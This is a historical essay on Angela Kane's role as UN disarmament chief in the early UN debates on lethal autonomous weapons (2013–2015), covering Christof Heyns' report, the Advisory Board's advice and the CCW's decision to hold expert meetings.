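# Angela Kane and the start of UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, 2013–2015

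## Who was Angela Kane, and what could a UN disarmament chief do about a new weapon?

Angela Kane, a German who spent most of her career at the United Nations, was its High Representative for Disarmament Affairs from March 2012 to May 2015. During her term, governments first debated autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The subject came before the UN Human Rights Council in May 2013. In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, agreed to discuss the subject, and they held meetings of experts in Geneva in May 2014 and April 2015.

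Kane took up her disarmament post late in a long career, but she already knew the field. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile *Ms Angela Kane*, she had worked on disarmament for several years and run the World Disarmament Campaign, a UN public information programme. She also served as a political officer with Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, took postings in Indonesia and Thailand, and was deputy to the UN's envoy in Ethiopia and Eritrea. From 2008 she was Under-Secretary-General for Management, in charge of budgets, staff, procurement and the renovation of the New York headquarters. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's spokesman announced her move to disarmament at the United Nations' *Noon briefing of 8 March 2012* (2012).

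Kane was an administrator and diplomat by background, but she had some experience writing rules for a technology that kept changing. In 1995 she took over the UN's new website. In a 2022 Carnegie Council podcast, *Is AI Upending Geopolitics?*, she recalled spending two years chairing a group that wrote internal rules for the site. The rules were out of date by the time the group finished.

Other weapons took up most of her time as High Representative. In 2013 she and her office headed the UN investigation into chemical weapons in Syria, under a procedure from the late 1980s that the UN had used only twice before, both times in 1992. In *Disarmer in Chief* (2014), an interview she gave to Arms Control Today that June, she described negotiating with the Syrian government over where the inspectors could go, and again after allegations of an attack at Ghouta. Someone shot at the team on the first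 day its convoy went in. Her other large job that year was the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for the international trade in conventional arms. Her office helped negotiate it, and after the General Assembly adopted it in April 2013, she had to persuade governments to ratify it. She also worked on nuclear disarmament throughout her term, with a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty due in 2015 and slow consultations over a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

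Judging roughly by her speeches, this left little room for autonomous weapons. *High Representative Statements (2013)*, a list kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has about 45 entries for the year, a few of them by her deputy. Only one title concerns autonomous weapons, that of a 30 May statement to the Human Rights Council, which was then debating a report by its investigator Christof Heyns. The list is incomplete, since it omits an article she wrote on the subject for the Huffington Post in July, and speeches with other titles may mention it in passing. In *Disarmament*, a lecture she gave in Ottawa that December, Kane (2013) devoted two sentences to the CCW's new interest in "killer robots" and most of the rest to nuclear, chemical and conventional arms. The following April she gave six lectures in New Zealand, which UNODA published as *The New Zealand Lectures on Disarmament*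 (2014). The fifth has three paragraphs on autonomous weapons and two others have a line or so each, while the rest of the collection is largely about nuclear weapons.

### The powers of the post

A High Representative is a civil servant with the rank of Under-Secretary-General. The United Nations (2008) bulletin on the job makes her accountable to the Secretary-General. She runs UNODA, advises him on arms control, disarmament and related security matters, and represents him when needed. States make the decisions by drafting resolutions, negotiating treaties and voting.

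Kane told Arms Control Today that much of the daily work consisted of servicing bodies that states had set up: the First Committee, where the General Assembly deals with disarmament; the Disarmament Commission, which deliberates for three weeks each spring; the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which by her account had negotiated nothing for 16 or 17 years; and the review meetings of several treaties. She said she also went to a lot of meetings and gave speeches urging governments to move in the direction she thought desirable.

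Kane had few staff and little money. She called UNODA the smallest office in the United Nations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts UNODA's budget at just over $10 million a year and counts 108 staff at the start of 2009, 14 of them in Geneva, where the CCW meets. Even the review of lessons from Syria, the most prominent work of her term, depended on donations. Two governments paid for the first round, and in June 2014 she was still looking for funds to finish the review.

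Kane told Arms Control Today that officials such as herself and the Secretary-General could not bring about disarmament agreements, but they could "speak out with a moral authority" and urge member states to reach them. Later in the interview, she applied the point to autonomous weapons. She said it was sometimes good to keep an issue alive, but member states had to pick it up. UN officials could raise such issues and talk them up, "but we're not the ones who can actually make it happen."

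She gave an example of what picking it up would involve. For the General Assembly to act on autonomous weapons, a government or a small group of them would have to draft a resolution, look for co-sponsors and negotiate the wording in the First Committee. The Assembly could then set up a group of governmental experts to study the matter and report back to all members. Kane could recommend these steps but could not take them herself. "It needs to have a motor behind it," she said, and the motor had to be a state. She also thought there was no use in officials trying to prompt action unless they sensed some movement among governments.

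This describes her formal powers accurately but perhaps slightly understates her informal ones. The people who brief a committee and advise the Secretary-General have some say in which subjects are discussed at all. When the Secretary-General's disarmament advisers first discussed emerging technologies, in early 2013, one of the two people who briefed them was Michael Spies, of Kane's own office. That gave her office influence over the agenda, which is much less than influence over what states then decide.

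### How the CCW works

The UN talks on autonomous weapons took place under the CCW. According to UNODA, this treaty consists of a framework convention, which holds the general rules, and five protocols, which hold the prohibitions. The protocols deal with weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. States join the protocols separately, so the number bound by each one differs.

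This design lets the parties cover a new weapon without renegotiating the whole treaty. Under Article 8, any state party may propose a further protocol on a type of conventional weapon that the existing protocols do not cover. Neither the High Representative nor the Secretary-General has this right.

The parties to the treaty organize its work around their annual meeting in Geneva. According to the United Nations, they use the meeting to review how the treaty is operating, consider what its experts have done and decide what the experts should do next. They can give the experts a mandate to negotiate a new protocol or only to study a problem. The difference matters because experts with a mandate to study a weapon can discuss it for years without anyone drafting a rule. In November 2013 the parties chose an informal meeting of experts, which had no power to negotiate.

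They also decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no party objects. A single government can therefore block a protocol or a mandate to negotiate one. It has less reason to block a few days of discussion, which commits it to nothing. The rule still applies to the expert group that now handles autonomous weapons, which must adopt its report by consensus under the mandate reproduced by the United Nations (2025). Governments can also withhold consensus on procedure. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how that year's annual meeting had to be informal because Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless observers were limited.

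Kane raised the other limit, the convention's membership, in 2014. By July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, while the United Nations has 193 members. A protocol would bind only the states that chose to accept it.

UNODA's role is to keep the meetings running. In November 2009 the parties created a small support unit in its Geneva branch. The unit's tasks, as listed in UNODA's *CCW Implementation Support Unit*, include administrative help, preparing documents and passing communications between the parties. The CCW's annual meeting probably has rules close to those of its sister conference on mines, whose rules the parties to the mines protocol amended in November 2013. Under the mines rules, set out in the United Nations' *Rules of procedure for annual conferences of the High Contracting Parties* (2013), the secretariat interprets speeches, translates and circulates papers, and prepares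 the records. It may also make a statement on any question under consideration, so a UN official could speak at the meeting but had no part in the decision.

### The ban on blinding lasers

People who wanted early action on autonomous weapons had one precedent within the CCW. In 1995 the parties adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. UNODA cites it as an example of banning a weapon before anyone had used it.

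Several people involved in that ban, or close to the subject, discussed it at a 2022 UNODA webinar. Louise Doswald-Beck, former head of the legal division at the International Committee of the Red Cross, recalled that Sweden had raised the issue internationally and that the Red Cross had supplied research and expert meetings. Governments took little interest at first, but momentum grew once the defence industry was nearly able to mass-produce the weapons. The ban was then difficult to draft because armies and civilians had many other uses for lasers and did not want to lose them. Michael Matheson, who had led the American delegation, said a narrow scope helped win over reluctant states. The protocol covers only serious and irreversible blindness, and only in people looking without optical aids.

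Protocol IV is narrower than the phrase "pre-emptive ban" suggests. It forbids the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons, but the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that it does not stop states from developing or stockpiling them. It has no inspections or sanctions, and it does not prohibit accidental blinding from lawful uses of lasers, such as against optical equipment.

The laser precedent has a further weakness as a model for autonomous weapons. Lawyers can describe a blinding laser in a sentence because it is a particular device with a particular purpose, whereas autonomy is a way of controlling a weapon that engineers could add to an aircraft, a ship or a gun. But the history of the laser ban does fit Kane's account of how such things happen. A government raised the issue and an outside body with expertise supplied the evidence, while the UN secretariat did not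 drive the process.

### The Advisory Board and its three categories

The Secretary-General can also turn to the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters, whose members he appoints in their personal capacity. In 2013 it had 15 members, plus the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, who served by virtue of her office. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2013) lists serving officials from the American State Department and the Chinese and Russian foreign services alongside professors and researchers. The officials could speak without committing their governments, but they were familiar with official policy. The Board met twice that year, first in New York and then in Geneva. It can make recommendations to the Secretary-General but has no authority over states.

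Emerging technologies were on its agenda for 2013, and the first session went badly. Drones dominated the discussion, the members had trouble settling on any one aspect, and they disagreed over whether to talk about the aircraft already in use or about autonomous ones that might follow. By the June session, after a smaller group had prepared the ground and a lawyer, Nils Melzer, had briefed them, they had a way of sorting the subject. They considered three categories, according to what was left for a human to do. The Board named no actual weapons, but it is easy enough to picture a case of each:

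- Human in the loop: a person controls the system, which can carry out by itself the tasks that the person delegates to it. A drone that flies its route on autopilot but fires only on its operator's command would belong here.
- Human on the loop: the system can run the targeting process by itself while an operator supervises in real time and can override it. An example would be a ship's gun that picks out and shoots at incoming missiles unless a sailor stops it.
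- Human out of the loop: the system can search for, identify, select and attack targets without human control. This would describe an aircraft sent over an area to destroy any tank that its software recognised.

The Board used the word "autonomous" only for the third category, and the debate that followed was mainly about weapons of that kind. Kane defined them similarly in her New Zealand lectures, as weapons that operate "on their own without human direction or intervention." The second category is harder to classify because, in the Board's wording, such systems only "theoretically" remain under supervision. If the sailor has three seconds to judge what the gun is shooting at, the power to stop it may be of little use.

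The members agreed that human operators controlled the armed drones of 2013 remotely in real time and that nothing in the drones' design made them indiscriminate. Objections concerned how governments used them, above all for targeted killing, and that was mainly a question of applying existing law. Public discussion often confused drones with autonomous weapons. Kane remarked in 2014 that everyone had heard of drones, but she doubted whether people knew the difference. The same aircraft would become an autonomous weapon if software chose the target and decided to fire.

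## How did her position compare with Christof Heyns' 2013 report?

Kane and Heyns agreed that governments should act on autonomous weapons before armies fielded them, and both feared that nobody would be held responsible for the deaths the weapons caused. Heyns went further than Kane in 2013. He doubted that a machine should ever decide to kill a person, and asked governments to halt testing, production and use until they had agreed on rules. Kane asked for restraint and wanted the UN's disarmament bodies to take up the subject.

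Heyns, a South African law professor, was the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert whom the Human Rights Council appoints to report on unlawful killing. He was not on the UN's staff, so he could make recommendations that a serving official might hesitate to make. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had asked in 2010 for a group of experts on robotic weapons. Heyns' report is dated 9 April 2013 and went online on 26 April, three days after a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.

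### Heyns' argument

Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, used the term lethal autonomous robotics, or LARs, for autonomous weapons as the American defence department and Human Rights Watch both defined them. He wrote that no army had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, though some weapons came close. Israel's Harpy, for example, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself. He expected armies to keep moving in this direction because people react more slowly than machines, and because the communication link to a remotely controlled aircraft may fail behind enemy lines.

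Heyns did not think human soldiers set a very high standard of conduct. He argued that a robot would not kill out of revenge or panic, and that it could hold its fire until someone shot at it. If engineers could build robots that obeyed the law better than people do, he thought armies might have a duty to use them.

Still, Heyns expected robots to have trouble with two rules of international humanitarian law. The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. A robot might not detect that a soldier was wounded or about to surrender, and in a guerrilla war it would often have to identify fighters by their behaviour. The rule of proportionality requires an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The value of a target changes as a battle goes on, and lawyers judge the attacker's decision by what a reasonable commander would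 have done. Heyns was unsure whether programmers could ever write software to make that judgement.

Heyns concluded that lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) might comply with international humanitarian law in some circumstances and not in others. A weapon that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to tell a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. He put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use LARs.

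Heyns next asked whom a court could hold responsible for an unlawful killing. A robot has no moral agency, so he considered the people involved with it. The law can punish a commander who fails to act when he knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime, but a commander may not understand a robot's software well enough to be held liable on that basis. Victims might sue the manufacturer, but they would have to do so in a foreign country, often without money. If no one could suitably be held responsible, Heyns thought the weapon should be considered unlawful for that reason alone. He suggested remedies, such as naming a responsible person before each use, or recording operations and reviewing the footage whenever the weapon had used lethal force.

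The report's most far-reaching argument applies even if LARs could obey the law and would save lives on average. Heyns wrote that one must still ask whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill." If it is, nothing else can justify using them, even against enemy soldiers. He thought that a human being has to make the decision and take on the burden of each death, and that machines, which lack both morality and mortality, should not have power over life and death. A robot built to meet the legal minimum would also never show mercy beyond what the law demands, as people can.

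This argument will not persuade someone who thinks that the number of dead matters more than how the decision was made. It also has a difficulty that Heyns partly acknowledged. People would still set a robot's goals and choose to switch it on, and one could say that they make the decision to kill at that point. His answer must be that this decision is too general, since nobody has considered the particular person who dies.

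Heyns recommended that every country declare a moratorium on LARs until there was an international framework. At a minimum, governments would stop using and deploying them, and would also stop testing, making, assembling, acquiring or transferring them. The list leaves out research and development, although his press release of 30 May, which Lawfare reproduced, called for a pause in "development and deployment." He also wanted the High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's senior human rights official, to convene a high-level panel from law, robotics, military operations, philosophy and other fields. The panel would report within a year on the technology, the adequacy of existing law and what to do next.

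### The debate of 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May. Wareham's (2013) *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* includes a transcript of what followed. Mary Wareham wrote her summary as coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but readers can check it against the transcript, which has statements on LARs from 19 states and three groups of states: the European Union, the Latin American and Caribbean countries, and the Organization of the Islamic Conference. All five permanent members of the Security Council spoke, and nobody opposed further discussion.

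Pakistan wanted to go beyond moratoria and consider a ban like the one on blinding lasers. Its delegate argued that drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a weapon once armies have it. Cuba and Sierra Leone supported the moratorium. The United States did not say whether it did, but its delegate pointed out that some weapons already met Heyns' definition, including the Aegis and Patriot missile defences that American forces had operated for decades. A moratorium on use might therefore have covered defensive weapons that no government was likely to switch off.

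Britain was the most openly opposed. Its delegate said that existing international law was sufficient and that Britain had no plans to call for or support a ban. Two accounts by campaigners, Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013), add that Britain also opposed a moratorium. The British remarks in the transcript of the debate do not mention one, but the campaigners may well have understood the position correctly, since a government that thinks the law is sufficient has little reason to want a pause.

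Much of the disagreement was about where to hold the talks. Britain, the United States and the European Union thought the subject belonged mainly outside the Human Rights Council. Brazil and France both suggested the CCW. Brazil thought the CCW could discuss future rules while the Council went on examining the matter from its own perspective, and it supported Heyns' proposed panel. France said the CCW had the necessary legal, technical and military expertise, and it questioned the need for a panel under the High Commissioner. Switzerland and Sierra Leone wanted the panel. Austria found the idea interesting but thought the Council was the wrong body to set it up.

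### Kane's statement and article

Kane did not attend the debate. Jarmo Sareva, who headed UNODA's branch in Geneva, read out a statement on her behalf, and Wareham gives the full text. Campaigners had met UNODA staff two days earlier to discuss possible UN action, but there is no evidence that this influenced her statement. Kane was more outspoken in her Huffington Post article, published on 15 July.

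Her concerns were closest to Heyns' on accountability. She said in the statement that there must be adequate human accountability at all times, and she asked how anyone could maintain it "when humans are no longer involved in the final decision." She also mentioned ethics, human rights law, international security and the spread of weapons. She questioned whether the measures for implementing the laws of war were adequate, and did not say that the laws themselves were adequate. She did not take up Heyns' argument that killing by machine might be wrong even if it saved lives. Both her texts are short, so the omission does not mean that she rejected it.

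In the article, Kane compared slowly changing law to a tortoise racing the hare of military technology. She argued that it is much easier to ban or control a weapon before an industry has grown up around it. Heyns had made nearly the same point, warning that vested interests might prevent control later. But Kane made him sound more certain than he was. She said he had concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to have the qualities needed to comply with humanitarian law, including human judgment and free will. Heyns had written that they might comply in some circumstances, and he mentioned free will only to warn that a robot's "autonomy" does not mean anything like it.

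Some of her examples were also poor, though the ban on blinding lasers did support her case for acting early. She cited the General Assembly's first resolution, which set up a commission in 1946 to plan the elimination of nuclear weapons. But the United States had already used two by then, and the commission never produced an agreement. She also offered Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as the outline of a code for military robots. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a weapon that obeyed it could not fire at enemy soldiers, whom the laws of war allow armies to attack.

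Kane's remedy was softer than Heyns' moratorium because it left each government to judge how much restraint was enough instead of requiring it to stop. The statement asked for "further consideration and action" without specifying the action. In the article she said that the problem required "some global standards" and that in the meantime states should exercise "utmost restraint and maximum transparency." Her wording was broader in one respect, since it covered development, which Heyns' list did not name. She neither endorsed nor rejected his moratorium in either text. Neither she nor Heyns called for a permanent ban in these documents, but the following year she urged military powers to outlaw the weapons, according to UNRCPD's *High Representative Kane in Telegraph (UK) Article Calling for Pre-emptive Ban* (2014).

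Kane and Heyns differed most clearly over the forum. Heyns wanted an international debate in several places, but he put the panel under the High Commissioner for Human Rights. Kane wrote in July that the UN's disarmament forums were "uniquely suited" to deal with several of the issues, and she singled out the First Committee of the General Assembly. The choice mattered because the Assembly, unlike the CCW, decides by majority, although its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does.

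In a 2018 talk for the Carnegie Council, Kane described and cited a report on armed drones that Heyns submitted to the General Assembly in September 2013. She recalled meeting him soon after he released the report and then raising it repeatedly with governments, hoping to move the discussion from the Assembly's human rights committee to the First Committee, "where I felt it clearly belonged." Her recollection fits her article, but it is weak evidence of what she did about his separate report on LARs.

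Heyns' report also had a wider scope. He discussed how governments might use LARs against demonstrators, in "wars" on drugs, or to kill suspected terrorists in countries where there was no armed conflict. Human rights law limits force in those situations more strictly than humanitarian law does in battle, and he expected robots to have even more trouble meeting those limits. Kane listed human rights law among her concerns but did not discuss policing, perhaps because her job was disarmament. Moving the subject to the CCW would narrow it whatever she intended, because that convention applies to armed conflict and not to riots and similar disturbances.

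### Can anyone be held responsible?

Kane's question about accountability already had one answer when she asked it. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban in November 2012, and the American military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied in February 2013, two months before Heyns' report. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, argued that people can be responsible for an attack that they do not control at the moment it happens. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is responsible for them. An operator commits a war crime by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into a place where the two are mixed. A commander who orders the attack, or who knows of it and does nothing, also commits one. The same weapon could lawfully attack tanks in an empty desert, so Schmitt saw no reason to ban the whole class. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman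 (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also called for regulation and thought proposals for a complete prohibition misguided.

Armies have so far mostly used autonomous weapons in settings like Schmitt's desert. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) reports that they use them against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It adds that the limits on where and against what these weapons may be used have recently been loosening. The more these limits loosen, the more often armies will face the difficult cases that worried Heyns.

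Human Rights Watch accepted part of Schmitt's argument. Bonnie Docherty, its senior researcher on arms, told the CCW's first expert meeting in May 2014 that a court could presumably convict someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to commit a crime, but she doubted that there would be meaningful accountability otherwise (Docherty 2014, *Statement to the Convention on Conventional Weapons Informal Meeting of Experts*). Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) developed the point, explaining in a passage quoted by the International Business Times why commanders would usually escape liability. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if he knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it, and that is hard to prove when the subordinate is a machine acting on its own.

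Suppose a commander sends a well-tested weapon to destroy tanks in an area where she reasonably believes there are no civilians. The software mistakes a farmer's tractor for a tank and kills him. Nobody programmed the weapon to do this, and the commander had no reason to expect it. Schmitt could reply that weapons have always malfunctioned, and that a missile that loses its guidance may also kill someone without anyone committing a crime. Human Rights Watch could answer that a missile does not choose its target. If a soldier had fired at the tractor, investigators could at least have asked what he saw and whether he had been reckless. When software chooses the target, some killings that might have been crimes if a soldier had chosen it are accidents instead.

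Schmitt was right that autonomy does not free everyone from responsibility. This answers Kane's question for cases in which someone intended the harm or took an obvious risk, but not for the tractor case. Heyns' proposal to name a responsible person in advance would only partly help, because it is hard to justify punishing someone for a death she could neither foresee nor prevent. He also suggested relying more on state responsibility. A government could compensate the farmer's family without a court finding anyone guilty, but that would not satisfy people who want a person to answer for each killing.

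### The human rights route after 2013

There is no sign that the High Commissioner convened Heyns' panel. In June 2014, after the CCW had held its first expert meeting, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) was still urging governments to carry out his recommendations, and it asked the Human Rights Council to keep the weapons on its agenda. When Heyns addressed the Council that month, only nine of the 32 speakers in the debate mentioned autonomous weapons, according to *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014) by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a member of the campaign.

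Delegations that mentioned autonomous weapons disagreed about which forum should discuss them. Brazil, Pakistan and the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation wanted the Human Rights Council to keep dealing with the subject. Australia, Britain and the United States wanted to confine it to disarmament bodies such as the CCW. At a WILPF event during the session, Heyns argued for widening the discussion to weapons police might use, including machines that fire tear gas or give electric shocks. He thought the Council should decide whether such weapons were compatible with human rights, and that other bodies would then have to regulate them accordingly. On 26 June the Council renewed his mandate for three years.

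On 15 June 2026, Volker Türk, then High Commissioner, told the Council that the autonomous weapons the UN had long warned about had become a reality. BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026), a news agency report of the speech, quotes him as calling on states to change their laws "to require human control and ensure accountability." Governments were due to decide later that year whether to begin negotiating a treaty.

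## How did autonomous weapons reach the CCW in November 2013, and what part did she play?

France took the subject of autonomous weapons to the CCW. The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel chaired the annual meeting in November 2013, and on the 15th the parties agreed by consensus to hold a meeting of experts the following year. By then Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's Advisory Board had also suggested the CCW, and Ban had encouraged the parties to look at autonomous weapons. Kane took an early interest in the subject and probably helped to bring it before the Board. But she did not expect governments to act so soon, and she would have preferred the General Assembly.

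### The Advisory Board's advice

Kane's interest seems to date from mid-2012. In June 2014 she told Arms Control Today that autonomous weapons had come up about two years earlier as a possible topic for the Advisory Board, and that she had felt the subject was ripe for "a closer look." The Board did discuss future topics in July 2012, according to the UN report on its work. If her memory is right, she was thinking about such weapons a few months before Human Rights Watch called for a ban. She did not say who first suggested the topic. Several Board members had regularly asked to go beyond the traditional subjects of nuclear and conventional arms, and Ban then put emerging technologies on the agenda for 2013.

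Drones took up most of the February session, but they were an awkward subject for disarmament advisers. Some members doubted that drones differed much from manned aircraft. Another view was that drones did not raise an arms control question at all, because the problem was that governments used them against people in other countries. Some members wanted a UN study of the humanitarian effects of armed drones, while others did not want the Board to get into human rights. Someone also argued that governments should try to prohibit a technology that had no military use yet, instead of merely limiting its spread, and members cited the prohibitions on blinding lasers and on placing weapons in outer space. This argument suited autonomous weapons much better than drones, which armies already flew.

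By the time the Board met again on 26 June, campaigners had launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Heyns had published his report and the Human Rights Council had debated it. These events probably changed the Board's focus as much as its own preparations did. On 28 June, Brehm (2013) presented the campaign's concerns directly to the members in *Article 36 briefing to UN Secretary General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament*, and Kathleen Lawand of the Red Cross spoke at the same session.

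The members noted that humanitarian law had coped with other new challenges in recent years, and that states already had a duty to make sure new weapons complied with it. Still, they thought autonomous weapons might raise new kinds of problems. The design of a weapon might itself call for disarmament measures, and they saw an ethical question about how far a machine should decide whether someone lives. They wrote that governments had a "rare opportunity and responsibility to react preventively," but would have to act quickly.

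The Board advised Ban to consider commissioning a comprehensive study of the technology and its legal and ethical limits, with help from the UN's disarmament research institute. Once governments understood the subject better, it said, he should promote talks in an existing forum "such as" the CCW, or in a new intergovernmental dialogue within the UN. The talks might produce a code of conduct, a road map or some other tool, but the Board did not ask for a treaty or for Heyns' moratorium. It also advised Ban to warn of the possible dangers of weapons "whose course of action is determined by machine algorithms," while acknowledging that new technology could serve peace too.

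This advice was mild, as one might expect from a panel that included serving American, Chinese and Russian officials. Brazil and France had already suggested the CCW in the Human Rights Council on 30 May, four weeks before the Board's second session. The Board's members saw a particular advantage in the CCW because its parties could make law if the talks showed a need for it.

### The decision in Geneva

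The subject came up next in October, in the General Assembly's First Committee. UNA-UK's *UN discussions on killer robots gather pace*, an article by a British member of the campaign, reports that several states publicly raised autonomous weapons for the first time at that session, and that two side events were well attended. Kane had singled out this forum in her July article, and she addressed it on 7 and 17 October. But no government drafted a resolution to set up a group of experts.

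France used the CCW instead. The provisional agenda for the November meeting (United Nations, 2013) covered mines, recruiting more parties and compliance with the convention, but not autonomous weapons, so France had to introduce the subject. Simon-Michel was well placed to do this because, as chairman, he could sound out delegations and give them a draft. He also had some reason to expect agreement, because in May nobody had opposed further discussion.

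Ban sent the parties a message, which he described the following March in remarks published as the United Nations' *Secretary-General Tells Advisory Board on Disarmament It Has Two Pressing Issues*. He said he had called for greater vigilance and encouraged the parties to look at every aspect of autonomous weapons, including their "potentially grave humanitarian impact" and the implications for humanitarian law. By his account, he did not ask them to prohibit the weapons. The message may have made it easier for hesitant governments to agree, but it cannot have given France the idea, since France had already named the CCW in May.

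The parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place from 13 to 16 May 2014, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW 2014 Meeting of Experts on autonomous weapons*. The mandate covered "emerging technologies" connected with lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), as far as they related to the convention's aims. The experts had no power to negotiate. Simon-Michel was to report to the next annual meeting under his own responsibility, so governments did not have to agree on any conclusions.

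Campaigners welcomed the draft mandate but thought it too weak. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scientists, lawyers and other specialists, told the meeting that more than 40 states had expressed concern about the weapons. In written recommendations, ICRAC asked for a formal group of governmental experts, to show that the parties took the matter seriously, and for five days of talks instead of the three in the draft. The parties settled on four days and kept the meeting informal.

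ICRAC also objected to two words in the draft, "lethal" and "emerging." A weapon that attacks only equipment is not lethal in the ordinary sense, but it could still help to start a war if two countries' machines reacted to each other unexpectedly. And a mandate about emerging technologies might discourage governments from examining weapons they already owned. The American delegate had mentioned two such systems, the Aegis and Patriot missile defences, in May. Governments that owned such systems had good reason to prefer the narrower wording, because it made a discussion easier for them to accept. Both words stayed in the mandate.

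A week after the decision, on 22 November, Ban issued a report to the Security Council on the protection of civilians. According to Article 36's *Presentation to the UN Secretary-General’s Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2014), the report drew attention to doubts about whether autonomous weapons could comply with the law. Stop Killer Robots' *Advising the UN Secretary-General* quotes him as wanting discussions to begin immediately and "not once the technology has been developed and proliferated." He also wanted the Red Cross and campaigners to be able to participate fully. The report seems to have been more urgent than his message to the CCW.

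### Kane's part in it

The best evidence that Kane contributed is that she took an interest before most governments did. She discussed the topic for the Board in 2012, one of her staff briefed the members, and she opened both of its 2013 sessions. She then wrote an article for the general public. Kane was Ban's adviser on disarmament, and she or her office may well have helped draft his message to the CCW, although no document shows it.

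Kane gave some of the credit to the Board. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters concludes its 61st session* (2014) reports that she opened its meeting on 5 March 2014 by urging members to act as "independent thinkers and innovators" rather than as representatives of their governments. According to Stop Killer Robots, she also thanked them for their "big impact" and called their recommendation of the CCW "a good and well-timed idea." Two days later Ban told them, "I took your advice." The members evidently agreed, recording the "acceptance of its recommendation" in the Board's 2014 report, published by the United Nations.

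These thanks may not mean much, since officials are usually polite to their advisers and governments did not do quite what the Board had recommended. The Board wanted a study before talks, but the CCW started talks without one. Ban called the study the Board's most important recommendation, but when he explained how he had followed its advice, he cited only his message to the CCW. In March 2014 the campaign still did not know whether anyone would carry out the study. The UN's disarmament research institute began a project on autonomous weapons that year, and the Board asked for another study, this time mainly about drones.

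Three months later, however, Kane told Arms Control Today that she had been surprised by how fast governments picked up the subject. Although she had written an article on it the year before, she had thought that "it wasn't quite ready for prime time yet, and I was wrong." She said that a year and a half earlier she would have called it not ripe. This is consistent with her early interest, because she could have thought the subject ready for 15 advisers in a closed room but not for a hundred governments. But it makes it less likely that she planned the CCW decision, since she thought the subject was premature.

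Kane also said that France had taken up the subject in the CCW on "very much their own initiative." She had not spoken to Simon-Michel since the expert meeting in May and did not know whether he wanted to continue in the CCW, so the two had probably not worked out a strategy together. She thought it made "a lot more sense" to go to the General Assembly first, though she called this a personal opinion and added that one forum did not exclude the other.

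Kane was probably not in Geneva when the parties decided. According to UNODA, they met on 14 and 15 November. UNODA's list of her statements shows that she spoke at the Seoul Defense Dialogue on the 12th and opened a joint UN and South Korean conference on disarmament on the 14th. It includes no statement by her to the CCW. The list is incomplete, and she might have flown to Geneva for the last day, but nothing suggests that she did. Reaching Critical Will's *2013 Meeting of States Parties* lists a statement from the Secretary-General, which someone else presumably read out.

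The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published a tribute to Kane, *UN's Angela Kane on killer robots*, shortly before she left office. It praised her for helping to explain the concerns and the need for talks between governments. Although the campaign had reason to be generous, it did not credit her with the decision, noting only that states had reached it during her tenure. That seems about right. Had Kane shown no interest in the subject, Heyns would still have written his report, the campaign would still have lobbied governments, and France would very likely have made the same proposal. France would have been much harder to replace, because a UN official had no right to propose a mandate to the parties.

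### Was the CCW the right forum?

The main argument for the CCW was that the governments most likely to build autonomous weapons already belonged to it. China, India, Russia and the United States all made statements at the November 2013 meeting, and campaigners could speak there too. A treaty drafted without the big military powers might not restrain them. Kane made a similar point about the Arms Trade Treaty. She told Arms Control Today that "you can have a lot of numbers," but that they had to add up to something meaningful, and that the treaty could not be fully effective without the major exporters and importers.

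Her objection to the CCW was that many countries did not belong to it. She did not mention its consensus rule, which has since proved the bigger obstacle. In the same interview, she said she saw "no other way" than consensus to take decisions at a planned conference on weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. She had good reason, since Israel would have faced some 17 Arab states and was unlikely to let them outvote it. The military powers could make much the same argument about autonomous weapons. The CCW was valuable because they took part, and the veto was one of the conditions for their taking part.

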